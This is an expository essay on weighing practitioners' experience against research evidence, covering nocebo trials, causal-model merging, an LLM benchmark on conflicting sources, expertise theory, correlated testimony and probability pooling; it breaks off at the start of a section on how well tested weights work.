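In *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021) studied 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects. Each person received twelve monthly bottles, of which four held statins, four held identical dummy tablets and four were empty. Participants scored their symptoms every day from 0 to 100. The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on dummy tablets and 16.3 on statins, so about 90 percent of the increase on statins also occurred on the dummy tablets.

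The participants were right that the tablets made them feel worse. Symptoms were bad enough for 26 of them to stop at least one statin month early, and 23 stopped a dummy month early. They could not have worked out from the timing whether the drug was the cause, because symptoms also eased after they stopped taking dummies. Symptoms fell by more than half within three days of stopping on 50 percent of occasions with statins and 60 percent with dummies.

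These results are averages too, so they could hide a few people who do react to statins. Howard and colleagues had planned to report a separate figure for each participant, but some of the figures were too erratic to use. The months without tablets helped separate a nocebo effect from aches that people would have had anyway. A similar trial of 200 patients, described in *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, could not make that distinction because everyone took either statins or dummy tablets throughout. It could only compare the two.

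The woman considering graded exercise therapy could not use this test. She would know whether she was exercising, and a relapse lasting months would spoil the next comparison. She would learn more from data on how many similar patients got much worse with the therapy and without it, broken down by how ill they were at the start.

### Combining causal models

Sometimes each side understands a different part of how something works. A causal model describes such an understanding as a set of variables and a rule for working out each variable's value from the values of its causes. Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern (2020), in *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, set out when two models can be merged. They knew from earlier work by Bradley, Dietrich and List that no method can merge every set of models and still meet certain reasonable-looking conditions, so they merge only compatible models.

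Two models are compatible if, for each variable they share, one describes the variable's causes in at least as much detail as the other. The more detailed model may add steps between a cause and its effect, but both must give the same result when the other shared variables have the same values. The merged model takes the rule for each variable from whichever model is more detailed on it. It keeps the conclusions of both models and lets a decision-maker examine actions that neither covers alone.

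This condition is strict. In one of their examples, two experts advising on a famine have incompatible models. One believes political conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields. The other believes conflict causes famine directly and has no effect on yields.

But perhaps the first expert never considered a direct effect, and the second never considered an effect on yields. Friedenberg and Halpern allow for this by recording each expert's focus area, the possible causes that the expert considered for each variable. One model "can explain" another's account of a variable if its author considered every cause that the other expert did, and some setting of the remaining factors reproduces each of the other expert's results. The merged model then takes its rule for that variable from the model that can explain the other.

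Suppose a researcher and a nurse both want to prevent pressure sores, which form when a patient lies in one position for too long. To keep the example simple, every rule in it holds without exception. The researcher has run two trials. In the first, patients got sores when staff turned them every four hours but not when turned every two. In the second, plastic mattress covers made patients' skin damp and breathable covers kept it dry. She never studied whether damp skin leads to sores. The nurse has noticed that patients with damp skin get sores even when she turns them every two hours, but she has never considered what makes the skin damp.

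The nurse's model can explain the researcher's account of sores, because her rule covers both turning and dampness, and it gives exactly the results of the first trial if the patients in that trial had dry skin. The researcher's model can explain the nurse's account of dampness, because the two kinds of cover would produce the damp and dry skin that she sees. The merged model therefore uses the nurse's rule for sores and the researcher's rule for dampness. It predicts that patients on plastic covers will get sores even if staff turn them every two hours, and that breathable covers would prevent this, which neither the researcher nor the nurse knew.

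Without the focus areas, the two models would look incompatible, because dampness appears in both but causes sores in only one. If the researcher had tested dampness and found it made no difference, the models really would contradict each other, and someone would need to collect more evidence.

This method could favour anyone with a long enough list of extra factors. A healer who says a remedy works only when the patient's "energy" is right can explain any trial result by assuming a different energy level each time. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore suggest giving an explanation less weight the more different settings of the extra factors it needs. The nurse's explanation needs only one setting, dry skin.

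When models remain incompatible, Alrajeh and colleagues suggest splitting them up and merging the parts that agree, and they show how to assign probabilities to the candidates. In the famine example, they add a third expert, whose model is compatible with the second expert's, and give the three experts a 40, 60 and 50 percent chance of being right. They then rule out every combination in which incompatible models would both be right, and rescale the remaining probabilities. The first model gets 14 percent, and the models in which conflict directly causes famine share the other 86 percent. The calculation treats the experts' mistakes as independent, which is doubtful if they learned from the same studies.

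Alrajeh and colleagues also assume that both sides mean the same thing by each variable. This assumption is often false for researchers and practitioners, who may use "recovery" or "graded exercise" to mean quite different things.

### Sorting conflicts between web pages

An assistant usually has a user's question and some web pages to work from, rather than two neat causal models. For *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues collected 458 questions with about nine Google results each, and sorted the questions by how the pages disagreed. Two annotators labelled each question separately and then settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. The table lists the five types and the response the researchers expect for each.

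| Type | Example | Expected response | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without adding doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers, without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Describe the debate and summarise each view neutrally | 115 |
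| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Use the latest information, and mention older figures if useful | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the inaccurate pages | 5 |

The five models tested identified the type of conflict correctly between 53.1 and 65.3 percent of the time. Always choosing "no conflict" would have scored 35 percent. With no hint about the type, models gave the expected kind of response to between 59 and 68 percent of questions. Telling them the correct type raised this by 24 points on average, but giving them their own guesses raised it by only 9. Models had the most trouble with conflicting opinions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with step-by-step reasoning switched on, handled 36.2 percent of those questions as expected without a hint and 87.9 percent when given the correct type. When it failed,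 it presented only one view or presented several but leaned heavily towards one. Gemini 2.5 Flash also graded all the responses, including its own, and its verdicts matched human judgments on 89 percent of a sample of 100.

Newer models do only slightly better. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used 406 of the same questions and found that Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the type 70.0 percent of the time, against 61.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Giving the newer model more time to reason lowered its score to 66.7 percent. It changed its label on 9.4 percent of questions when the researchers shuffled the pages, compared with 3.4 percent when they reran the test unchanged. When they planted one false page in each of 96 sets of pages that otherwise agreed, the model reported misinformation in only 52 percent of the sets. Gemini's Flash models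 are built for speed and low cost, so the strongest models may do better.

For disputes between researchers and practitioners, the third type is too broad. It includes both "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?", which trials can answer. A neutral summary suits the first question but could create false balance on the second, presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one. The scheme also has no separate type for disagreements between a claim about an average and a claim about particular cases. The assistant would probably class these as complementary information, since one person can accept both claims, but only if it realises that the claims are about different things.

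### Mixed reasons and missing facts

*Why do scientists disagree?* (Dieckmann and Johnson, 2019) points out that a dispute can have several causes at once. The argument over graded exercise, for example, involves different patients, different definitions of recovery and different views of how much risk is acceptable. An assistant would do better to split such a dispute into separate claims and find the reason for the disagreement over each than to give the whole dispute a single label.

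The assistant should also be careful with other people's explanations of a disagreement. Dieckmann and Johnson surveyed Americans about why scientists disagree on subjects such as dietary salt and nanotechnology. The explanations people chose depended more on their attitudes and worldviews than on what they knew. A user who says that researchers are hiding the truth to protect their funding may therefore be expressing a general distrust of science.

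The assistant often lacks the facts it needs. When Cattan and colleagues searched for "When did Toyota first come?", the short extracts in the search results gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that these were dates of different events in the company's history. An assistant could clear that up by opening the pages, but a patient's forum post may not say how ill the writer was before the therapy, what the therapist did or what else changed that month. The assistant can't ask the people who wrote the posts for these details, though it can ask the woman how ill she is.

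## How much weight practical experience deserves

Years of practice can teach people things that no study has recorded, but can also make them confident about things it hasn't taught them. The weight a practitioner's claim deserves therefore depends on how they could have come to know it, and length of experience alone is a poor guide.

### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in the 1960s by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was recognizing a face. Most people could pick out a friend in a crowd of a thousand, but few could describe the friend well enough for a stranger to find them. Another was cycling. To stay upright at a given angle of lean, a rider must follow a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Almost no cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not help a beginner.

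People can be right without being able to say why. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how, so researchers questioned them about particular cases and listed the signs they had responded to. Some of the signs were not yet in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became the basis of a training programme.

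Before those interviews, an assistant would have found little in the literature to support the nurses, although they were right. But being unable to explain a judgment is not a sign of skill, since good nurses and bad gamblers both say "I can just tell." Kahneman and Klein note that people without skill are even less likely than skilled people to know where their hunches come from.

### Doing the work and talking about it

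In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) count practitioners as well as researchers as experts, and distinguish two kinds of expertise. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about that work competently with the people who do it. The distinction came from their own research, since sociologists who study a science usually learn to discuss it but rarely to practise it. An *American Scientist* review of their later work gives Collins as the prototype of interactional expertise, because he could discuss gravitational waves well enough to pass for an expert but could not do the experiments or work through the mathematics.

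Collins and Evans regard the Cumbrian sheep farmers as a second group of specialists, though one without certificates. They ask the reader to imagine that London financiers had bought the farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would then have had the owners' right to a say, but the farmers would still have been the ones who knew about sheep. Similarly, a patient has a right to decide about her own treatment regardless of how much she knows about it, but that right does not make her beliefs about its effects more accurate.

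Experience is necessary for this kind of expertise but not sufficient. The two sociologists point out that someone may have spent years lying in bed in the morning without becoming an expert at it. A scientific qualification also carries no authority outside the holder's specialism, so a physicist's doctorate gives no extra weight to their opinion of a diet.

They also describe a case in which the public's judgment deserved less weight than it got. In 1984 Britain's electricity board invited the public to watch a train crash at high speed into a flask used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived. Specialists noticed that there were no rails beyond the point of impact, where they could have pierced the flask, and that the wagon under the flask had no wheels, which could have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. The spectators could not tell from watching the crash whether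 it was a hard enough test.

Collins and Evans drew on Wynne's interviews with the farmers, but Wynne objected to their approach. In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?* (2008), he says that Collins and Evans treat public disputes as contests over who has the knowledge to answer a question such as "what are the risks?", when people are often disputing whether that is the right question. Once officials label a new technology a "risk issue", anyone who still objects looks ignorant about the risk, even if they objected to something else. He thinks people who worry about a risk also worry about having to depend on the institutions that manage it.

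Wynne accepts that scientists know more about technical questions within their training, so his objection is mainly about which question an assistant should answer. If the woman with chronic fatigue syndrome asks whether graded exercise is safe, and the assistant reports only the rate of serious adverse events, it has adopted the researchers' definition of safety without asking what she means by it. But if she wants to know whether exercise caused other patients' relapses, his argument gives no reason to prefer one answer to another.

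### Which kind a language model could have

A language model has no contributory expertise in nursing, hill farming or living with an illness, because it does none of these things. But it can do the work in fields where the work consists of writing, such as programming.

Interactional expertise is a more plausible candidate for the other fields, because people acquire it through language. GPT-4o successfully extracted experienced teachers' methods from written dialogues, which fits this idea. However, Collins learned by talking to physicists who could correct him immediately, while a model learns largely from what people happened to write down.

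Collins and Evans's Imitation Game could test this. Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise* describes it as a way to study groups whose culture or experience differs. A member of one group questions another member and an outsider pretending to belong, and tries to tell them apart. If ME/CFS patients could not tell an assistant from a fellow patient, that would show that the assistant can talk as patients do, but not that what it says is true.

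In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) describes a "weak" sense of "expert" that may suit an assistant better. A weak expert knows the evidence on a question and what the leading researchers make of it, but may still be wrong about the answer.

An assistant that has to combine two sides' judgments would be seriously handicapped if it were fluent in only one side's language. Collins and Evans argue that two groups can pool what they know as long as one of them can talk competently about the other's work, but that this group is then responsible for combining the knowledge. The other group needs a representative who can check that the result is fair to it. AIDS activists in San Francisco had to learn the language of clinical trials before researchers would listen to them. A translator between two fields needs this ability, called interactional expertise, in both, so a model that learned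 about patients' accounts mainly from researchers' summaries would be poorly equipped to translate.

### When practice produces skill

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein studied fire commanders whose intuition worked. They expected to disagree about when to trust intuition but found that they mostly agreed. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under conditions that can be specified.

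Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for trusting judgment based on experience. The environment must be regular enough to contain signs that reliably indicate what will happen next, and people must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but practice makes them better at spotting favourable bets.

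These conditions apply to tasks rather than professions. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found expertise among livestock judges, test pilots and soil judges, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and personnel selectors. Nurses and physicians appeared on both lists because they were skilled at some of their tasks but not others.

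A nurse judging whether a patient is about to deteriorate meets both conditions. Patients show early signs, the outcome is usually clear within hours or days, and she has seen many patients. An assistant should take her warning seriously even if she can't give a reason. If she says that patients do better in the long run when the ward discharges them early, her experience deserves much less weight, because she rarely sees them after they leave.

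A therapist finds out within seconds whether a remark has upset a client, and can become very good at running a session. Long-term outcomes are harder to judge, because clients leave and seldom report back, and those who do may have improved for other reasons. Kahneman and Klein describe the feedback that psychotherapists get on their long-term failures as "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Success within sessions may therefore make a therapist overconfident about long-term outcomes.

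Professionals rarely beat simple formulas at such predictions. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgments with a formula's. The formula did better in 63 studies, the two did about equally well in 65, and the professionals did better in 8. One reason is that formulas, unlike people, treat the same information the same way every time.

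Patients who report side effects get quick feedback, but it can mislead them, as it did the people in the statin trial who felt worse on dummy tablets. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls an environment "wicked" when it teaches the wrong lesson. He gives the example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would soon develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

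Patients can better judge an activity's effects when they have repeated it many times. A woman who has lived with ME/CFS for ten years may have done too much a hundred times and usually collapsed a day or two later. The delay makes the pattern harder to see, but a hundred trials under varied circumstances can reveal it. A course of graded exercise therapy gives her only one trial. Her opinion of how far she can safely walk today therefore deserves more weight than her opinion of what the therapy did to her, even if she is equally sure of both.

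An assistant can learn little from her certainty. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but his certainty did not fade. He and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how consistent the information is rather than how good it is, so someone who has read fifty similar stories can be very confident with little evidence.

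### What a person could have noticed

People can observe a symptom, but they have to infer its cause. To tell an observation from an inference, it helps to ask whether the person would have noticed if the claim were false. A woman who says her legs hurt after exercising would have noticed if they hadn't. But if she says exercise caused the pain, she might not have noticed if she was wrong, because pain caused by a virus might have felt the same.

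Goldman illustrates the point with a listener who sits in a parked car with her eyes closed while a man nearby describes the passing traffic. She has some reason to believe him until she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold. She can no longer rely on what he says about the cars' colours, though he could still be right about how loud they are. Similarly, a patient's inability to observe causes is no reason to doubt what she says about her pain.

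Researchers make inferences too. Trial staff see the numbers that patients circle on a questionnaire and infer from them that someone has recovered. The dispute over the PACE trial was largely about that inference.

### Choosing between people who disagree

Goldman asks how a layperson could sensibly choose between two experts who contradict each other, without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence:

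- the arguments each one gives, and how well each answers the other's
- how many other experts agree with each
- how other experts rate them, including their formal qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their record of being right

Laypeople often can't judge whether an argument's technical premises are true, but they may still notice that one side keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer to its own. Goldman takes this as a sign of greater expertise, though he warns that a quick, smooth delivery can come from coaching. An assistant can follow a long exchange in journals more easily than most users can, but if a patient has never published a reply to her critics, that doesn't mean they have the better argument.

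Qualifications are little help in judging practitioners whose skill nobody certifies. For example, no qualification exists for living with a chronic illness, so a patient's lack of one isn't evidence that they know little about it.

Experts' interests can show in their conclusions. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Practitioners can have interests too, since a surgeon who defends an operation may earn a living from it.

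Goldman thinks a person's track record may be the best evidence of all. Laypeople can often judge it, because a claim that only a specialist can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. For example, few people could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day could see whether it happened. The Cumbrian farmers used this test when they lost faith in officials whose three-week ban had become indefinite. The test is harder to apply to practitioners because most of their predictions go unrecorded. A ward could log its nurses' warnings and compare them with what happened, which would give an assistant with access to the log much better evidence than the nurses' years of service.

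*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether a novice who assesses the people instead of the issue ends up with a better-justified belief. This doubt applies less to an assistant, which can often examine part of the issue directly, for instance by checking whether a trial included anyone too ill to leave home. Goldman's tests are most useful for the parts it can't examine.

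### Testimony as evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a report supports a claim. It is the probability that the person would make the report if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false:

likelihood ratio = P(report | claim true) ÷ P(report | claim false)

The odds of the claim after the report equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the report is no evidence either way.

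A patient's report of a symptom should be weighed separately from the patient's view of its cause, because the same honest patient can give strong evidence of the first and weak evidence of the second. Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 percent of people with leg pain report it when asked, and 3 percent of people without leg pain also report it. A report is then 30 times as likely from someone who has the pain, which raises a 50 percent probability of pain to about 97 percent. Now suppose that, among people who had leg pain soon after exercising, 80 percent of those whose pain was caused by the exercise blame the exercise, and 60 percent of those whose pain had another cause also blame it, because of the timing. Blaming the exercise is then only 1.33 times as likely when the exercise was the cause, which raises a 50 percent probability that it was the cause to about 57 percent.

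When a second person agrees with the first, the second ratio has to take account of what the first one said. Goldman shows that for two people, X and Y, the combined ratio is

P(X's report | true) ÷ P(X's report | false) × P(Y's report | X's report, true) ÷ P(Y's report | X's report, false).

If Y is a blind follower who repeats whatever X says, the second fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. The same holds for someone who repeats X only 40 percent of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general. Copying can be informative if people choose carefully whom to copy. If thirty nurses adopt a colleague's method after watching her use it, that is some evidence that it works, because they would have been less likely to adopt a method that failed.

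### Who posts and who stays silent

A forum report can be weak evidence of how often a therapy causes harm, because people choose whether to post. Suppose 10,000 people have had a therapy that harmed either 5 or 20 percent of them, and each person harmed has a 2 percent chance of posting about it. At least one post is almost certain at either rate, so finding one has a likelihood ratio of about 1. It shows that somebody had a bad experience, but hardly helps distinguish the two rates.

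Counting the posts helps only if the assistant knows what share of harmed patients post. The assistant would expect forty posts if the therapy harmed 20 percent of patients and 2 percent of those harmed posted, but also if it harmed 5 percent and 8 percent of those harmed posted.

Surveys of volunteers have a similar problem, but an assistant can at least work out how much it might matter. In the patient surveys of graded exercise, 55 percent of those who had tried it reported a bad outcome, or odds of 55 to 45. If people with bad outcomes were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, dividing the odds by three gives a true rate of about 29 percent. If they were ten times as likely, the true rate would be about 11 percent.

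Only 4 percent reported a bad outcome with pacing, so the odds were about 29 times lower than with the other therapy. Selective response could explain the whole gap only if its effect were 29 times stronger for one therapy than for the other, which seems like a lot.

Silence can also mislead, by hiding what practitioners believe. One farmer whom Wynne interviewed had a brother working at Sellafield and knew that blaming the plant could damage relationships he valued. Others believed the plant was partly responsible but avoided saying so in public for fear of upsetting local relations, so a count of public complaints would have missed them.

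### A hundred reports that are not independent

Members of a patient forum read one another's posts, and some attend the same clinics. Their mistakes may therefore be alike. Suppose each of n reports is an equally good estimate of something, with variance v (a measure of how widely the estimates scatter), and the correlation between any two is r. The variance of their average is v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n. As *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) explains, setting this equal to the variance of an average of independent reports gives the number of independent reports that would be equally precise:

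effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

For 100 reports with a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 100 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.2) = 100 ÷ 20.8, or about 5. The table gives it for other cases.

| Reports | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 19.6 | 5.0 |

The effective number of reports cannot exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between them, however many there are. When r is 0.2, the limit is 5. The first ten reports then count as 3.6 independent ones, and the next 990 add only 1.4.

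If each report has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, five independent reports multiply an assistant's odds by about 8. Treating all 100 reports as independent would multiply them by about 400 quadrillion.

Whether 0.2 is realistic depends on the forum. Researchers who study people in groups use the same formula, and *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations within groups lie between 0 and 0.20. That makes 0.2 high for people who only attend the same class, but forum members also influence one another. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) shows that if each member follows one opinion leader with probability π, and the leader is exactly as accurate as the members, the correlation is π². A correlation of 0.2 would then mean that members follow the leader about 45 percent of the time.

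The formula concerns shared errors, which agreement alone does not show. A hundred patients may all say that a tablet tastes bitter because it does, without having influenced one another. Their reports could share errors if they had all read the same alarming post or seen the same careless therapist.

The formula also measures the precision of an average, not the chance that a majority is right. *The Phases of Hierarchy* considers a group whose members all copy one voice with some probability and otherwise judge independently. If 101 people are each right 60 percent of the time, and there is a 20 percent chance that they all copy one voice, every pair has a correlation of 0.2. The formula treats them as about five independent people, whose majority would be right 68 percent of the time, but the group's majority is right about 90 percent of the time. An assistant should therefore use the formula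 as a warning against simply counting people, not as an exact way to convert correlated opinions into independent ones.

Researchers' opinions can be correlated too. Ten guidelines that rely on the same trial provide little more evidence than one, and a user who consults several AI assistants may get the same mistake from all of them. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who were each right 70 percent of the time. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden scores that determined whether each adviser was right, all 14 were wrong on about one question in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, about one in 66.

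### Fair and unfair discounting

All these reasons for giving testimony less weight can also serve as excuses. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls wrongs done to people as sources of knowledge "epistemic injustice" and describes two forms. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice about who someone is leads a listener to believe them less than they deserve. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts people need to make sense of their experience or explain it to others.

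Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd, also philosophers, argue that patients are especially exposed to both. Health workers may presume that an ill person is too upset or confused to be reliable. Patients may also struggle to describe what illness is like in terms that clinicians recognise, and staff may treat what they say as irrelevant.

Training text can add to the problem. Khanna and Li note in *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) that Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but very little presence on the platforms that supply training data, while Icelandic, with about 320,000 speakers, has a disproportionately large presence. A model's training data may therefore include almost nothing of what Javanese-speaking farmers have learned.

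The main reply is that listeners must sometimes discount testimony, and that doing so is unjust only if their reason is bad. For example, someone might doubt a patient's account of a drug's effect because nobody can feel the difference between a drug reaction and a coincidence. Doubting the account for that reason is not prejudice against patients, but a prejudiced listener can give the same reason.

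A surgeon's "my patients do better with this operation" and a patient's "this therapy made me worse" rest on the same kind of evidence. An assistant that accepts the surgeon's causal claim but doubts the patient's is responding to status. Researchers can test a model for this prejudice by attributing the same statement to a doctor in one prompt and a patient in another, with everything else unchanged.

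A fair discount also applies only to the claims there is reason to doubt. Doubting that exercise caused a relapse is no reason to doubt that the relapse happened or that it lasted three months. A listener with a good reason for doubt can usually say what evidence would remove it, such as a symptom diary begun well before the therapy or a follow-up of every patient at a clinic. If no evidence patients could provide would change the listener's mind, the listener has probably prejudged them.

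Hermeneutical injustice is harder to detect because it may leave no testimony to discount. If researchers ask patients only about their average fatigue, their trial can't record a collapse that begins two days after exertion. An assistant should therefore check what researchers asked before treating their silence about a harm as evidence that the harm is rare.

Giving practical experience extra weight to make up for past unfairness would not make a report more accurate. Supporters of facilitated communication believed they were finally listening to people others had ignored, and they saw the sceptics' doubts as prejudice. But the facilitators were writing the messages, so anyone who believed the messages was attributing to disabled people words that were not their own.

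## Ways to combine several judgments into one

Suppose specialists think there is a 1 percent chance that a new drug can damage hearing, and the nurses who give it think the chance is 50 percent. Suppose also that an assistant has checked that both groups mean the same drug, dose and kind of damage. If it wants to give a single figure, it needs a rule for combining the two probabilities. Statisticians call this process pooling.

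### Averaging probabilities or odds

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each side counts, and they add up to 1. With equal weights, the result is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.255, or 25.5 percent.

The logarithmic pool uses odds instead, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. It raises each side's odds to the power of that side's weight and multiplies the results:

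odds = (odds₁)^w₁ × (odds₂)^w₂

The specialists' odds are 1 to 99 and the nurses' are 1 to 1. With equal weights, the pooled odds are √(1/99 × 1), or about 0.10, which is a probability of about 9 percent.

The two pools differ because the logarithmic pool is more sensitive to small probabilities. If the specialists lowered their figure from 1 to 0.1 percent, the linear pool would drop by less than half a percentage point, while the logarithmic pool would fall to about 3 percent. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the logarithmic result as an example.

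This sensitivity is useful when each person has nearly ruled out a different possibility. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the example of a monster hiding under one of three beds. One person is almost sure it isn't under the first bed, another is almost sure it isn't under the second, and each is otherwise undecided. Together, their judgments suggest it is probably under the third. The logarithmic pool gives that bed a probability of 94.6 percent, but the linear pool gives it only 49.98 percent, the same as each person's own estimate. The logarithmic pool has typically done better on real forecasts too.

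But the logarithmic pool also means that anyone who says 0 percent can override everyone else. A single specialist who called hearing damage impossible would bring the pooled figure to zero, unless someone else said it was certain.

### What each formula keeps and loses

When new evidence arrives, the combined figure can depend on whether the assistant pools the two sides' figures before or after updating them. Suppose a study produces a result that is ten times as likely if the drug damages hearing as if it doesn't. The logarithmic pool gives about 50 percent in either order. The linear pool gives 77 percent if the assistant pools first and 50 percent if it updates first.

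Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, argue that this may not be a fault. The nurses would have thought the study's result about five times as likely as the specialists did, so they arguably deserve more weight once the result is known. If their weight rises from 50 to 83 percent, updating first also gives 77 percent.

The logarithmic pool has a different weakness. Unlike the linear pool, it can give an event a different probability depending on how the other outcomes are divided. In another of Elkin and Pettigrew's examples, two people both think there is a 50 percent chance of no rain, but they disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. Pooling over three outcomes (heavy rain, light rain and no rain) gives about a 51.5 percent chance of no rain, while pooling over two (rain and no rain) gives 50 percent. An assistant's figure for "no hearing damage" could similarly change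 just because the assistant had divided the damage into mild and severe.

*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result showing that no formula can avoid both problems unless it copies one person. Some statisticians reply that a pooled figure is nobody's actual belief, so it doesn't need to behave like one.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, say that the right formula depends on what the opinions are based on. They think the linear pool can be defended as a fair procedure that gives everyone a say, but not as a way of using evidence well. The logarithmic pool suits people who interpret the same information differently. For people who have separate information, they recommend a multiplicative pool. If two people started from the same odds, this pool multiplies their current odds and divides by the starting odds, so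 that the starting odds count only once.

The table shows what these formulas give for the drug.

| Method | Pooled chance of hearing damage |
|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 25.5% |
| Linear, two-thirds of the weight on specialists | 17.3% |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | 9.1% |
| Logarithmic, two-thirds of the weight on specialists | 4.5% |
| Multiplicative, both sides started at 1% | 50% |
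| Multiplicative, both sides started at 10% | 8.3% |
| Multiplicative, both sides started at 50% | 1% |

The last three rows differ so much because the starting point determines what each side must have learned. If everyone started at 1 percent, the specialists have found nothing that changed their minds and all the evidence comes from the nurses, whereas if everyone started at 50 percent, the nurses have learned nothing. The two current figures don't reveal where they started, so an assistant that picks a formula is making a judgment about the evidence.

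The assistant might also trust each side more on the questions that side knows best, but this can produce inconsistent probabilities when the claims are connected. Suppose specialists give 90 percent to no damage, 5 percent to mild damage and 5 percent to severe damage, while nurses give 40, 50 and 10 percent. If the assistant follows the nurses on mild damage and the specialists on the other two, its probabilities add up to 145 percent. Dietrich and List point out that a linear pool is only sure to avoid this if each person's weight stays the same for every outcome.

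Elkin and Pettigrew also consider keeping a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Listing both sides' figures satisfies every condition they examine, including some that no single-number formula meets. But a range of 1 to 50 percent does little to help a patient decide whether to take the drug.

### Setting weights with test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a way to set the weights by testing people. In this method, known as the classical model, everyone on the panel is called an expert. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes how it works.

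The organisers first write seed questions, whose answers they know or will soon learn but the panel does not. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten, while Hanea and Nane prefer at least 15. For each question, a panel member gives three numbers, chosen so that they think the true value has a 5 percent chance of being below the lowest, a 50 percent chance of being below the middle one and a 95 percent chance of being below the highest. These numbers mark out four intervals. A well-calibrated person's intervals should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true values.

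The calibration score measures how closely the results match these percentages. If M is the number of questions and s₁ to s₄ are the shares of true values that fell in each interval, the mismatch is

D = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)].

The score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. (Formally, it is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds D.) Someone whose ten true values fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the intervals scores 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. Someone whose values fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores about 0.002, because six of the ten fell outside a range that should have held nine.

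A person could do well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so a separate information score rewards narrow ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while answers of 5, 15 and 25 score 1.21.

Each person's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, and anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff gets zero weight. The organisers usually choose the cutoff that gives the combined answer the best score. They then use the weights in a linear pool on the questions they care about. In practice, calibration affects the weights far more than information does. In the example above, the first person's calibration score is more than 400 times the second's, while the highest information score in a set of 322 experts was only about 15 times the lowest.

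### How well the tested weights work

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts. About three-quarters of the experts were so poorly calibrated that a standard statistical test would reject their stated probabilities.

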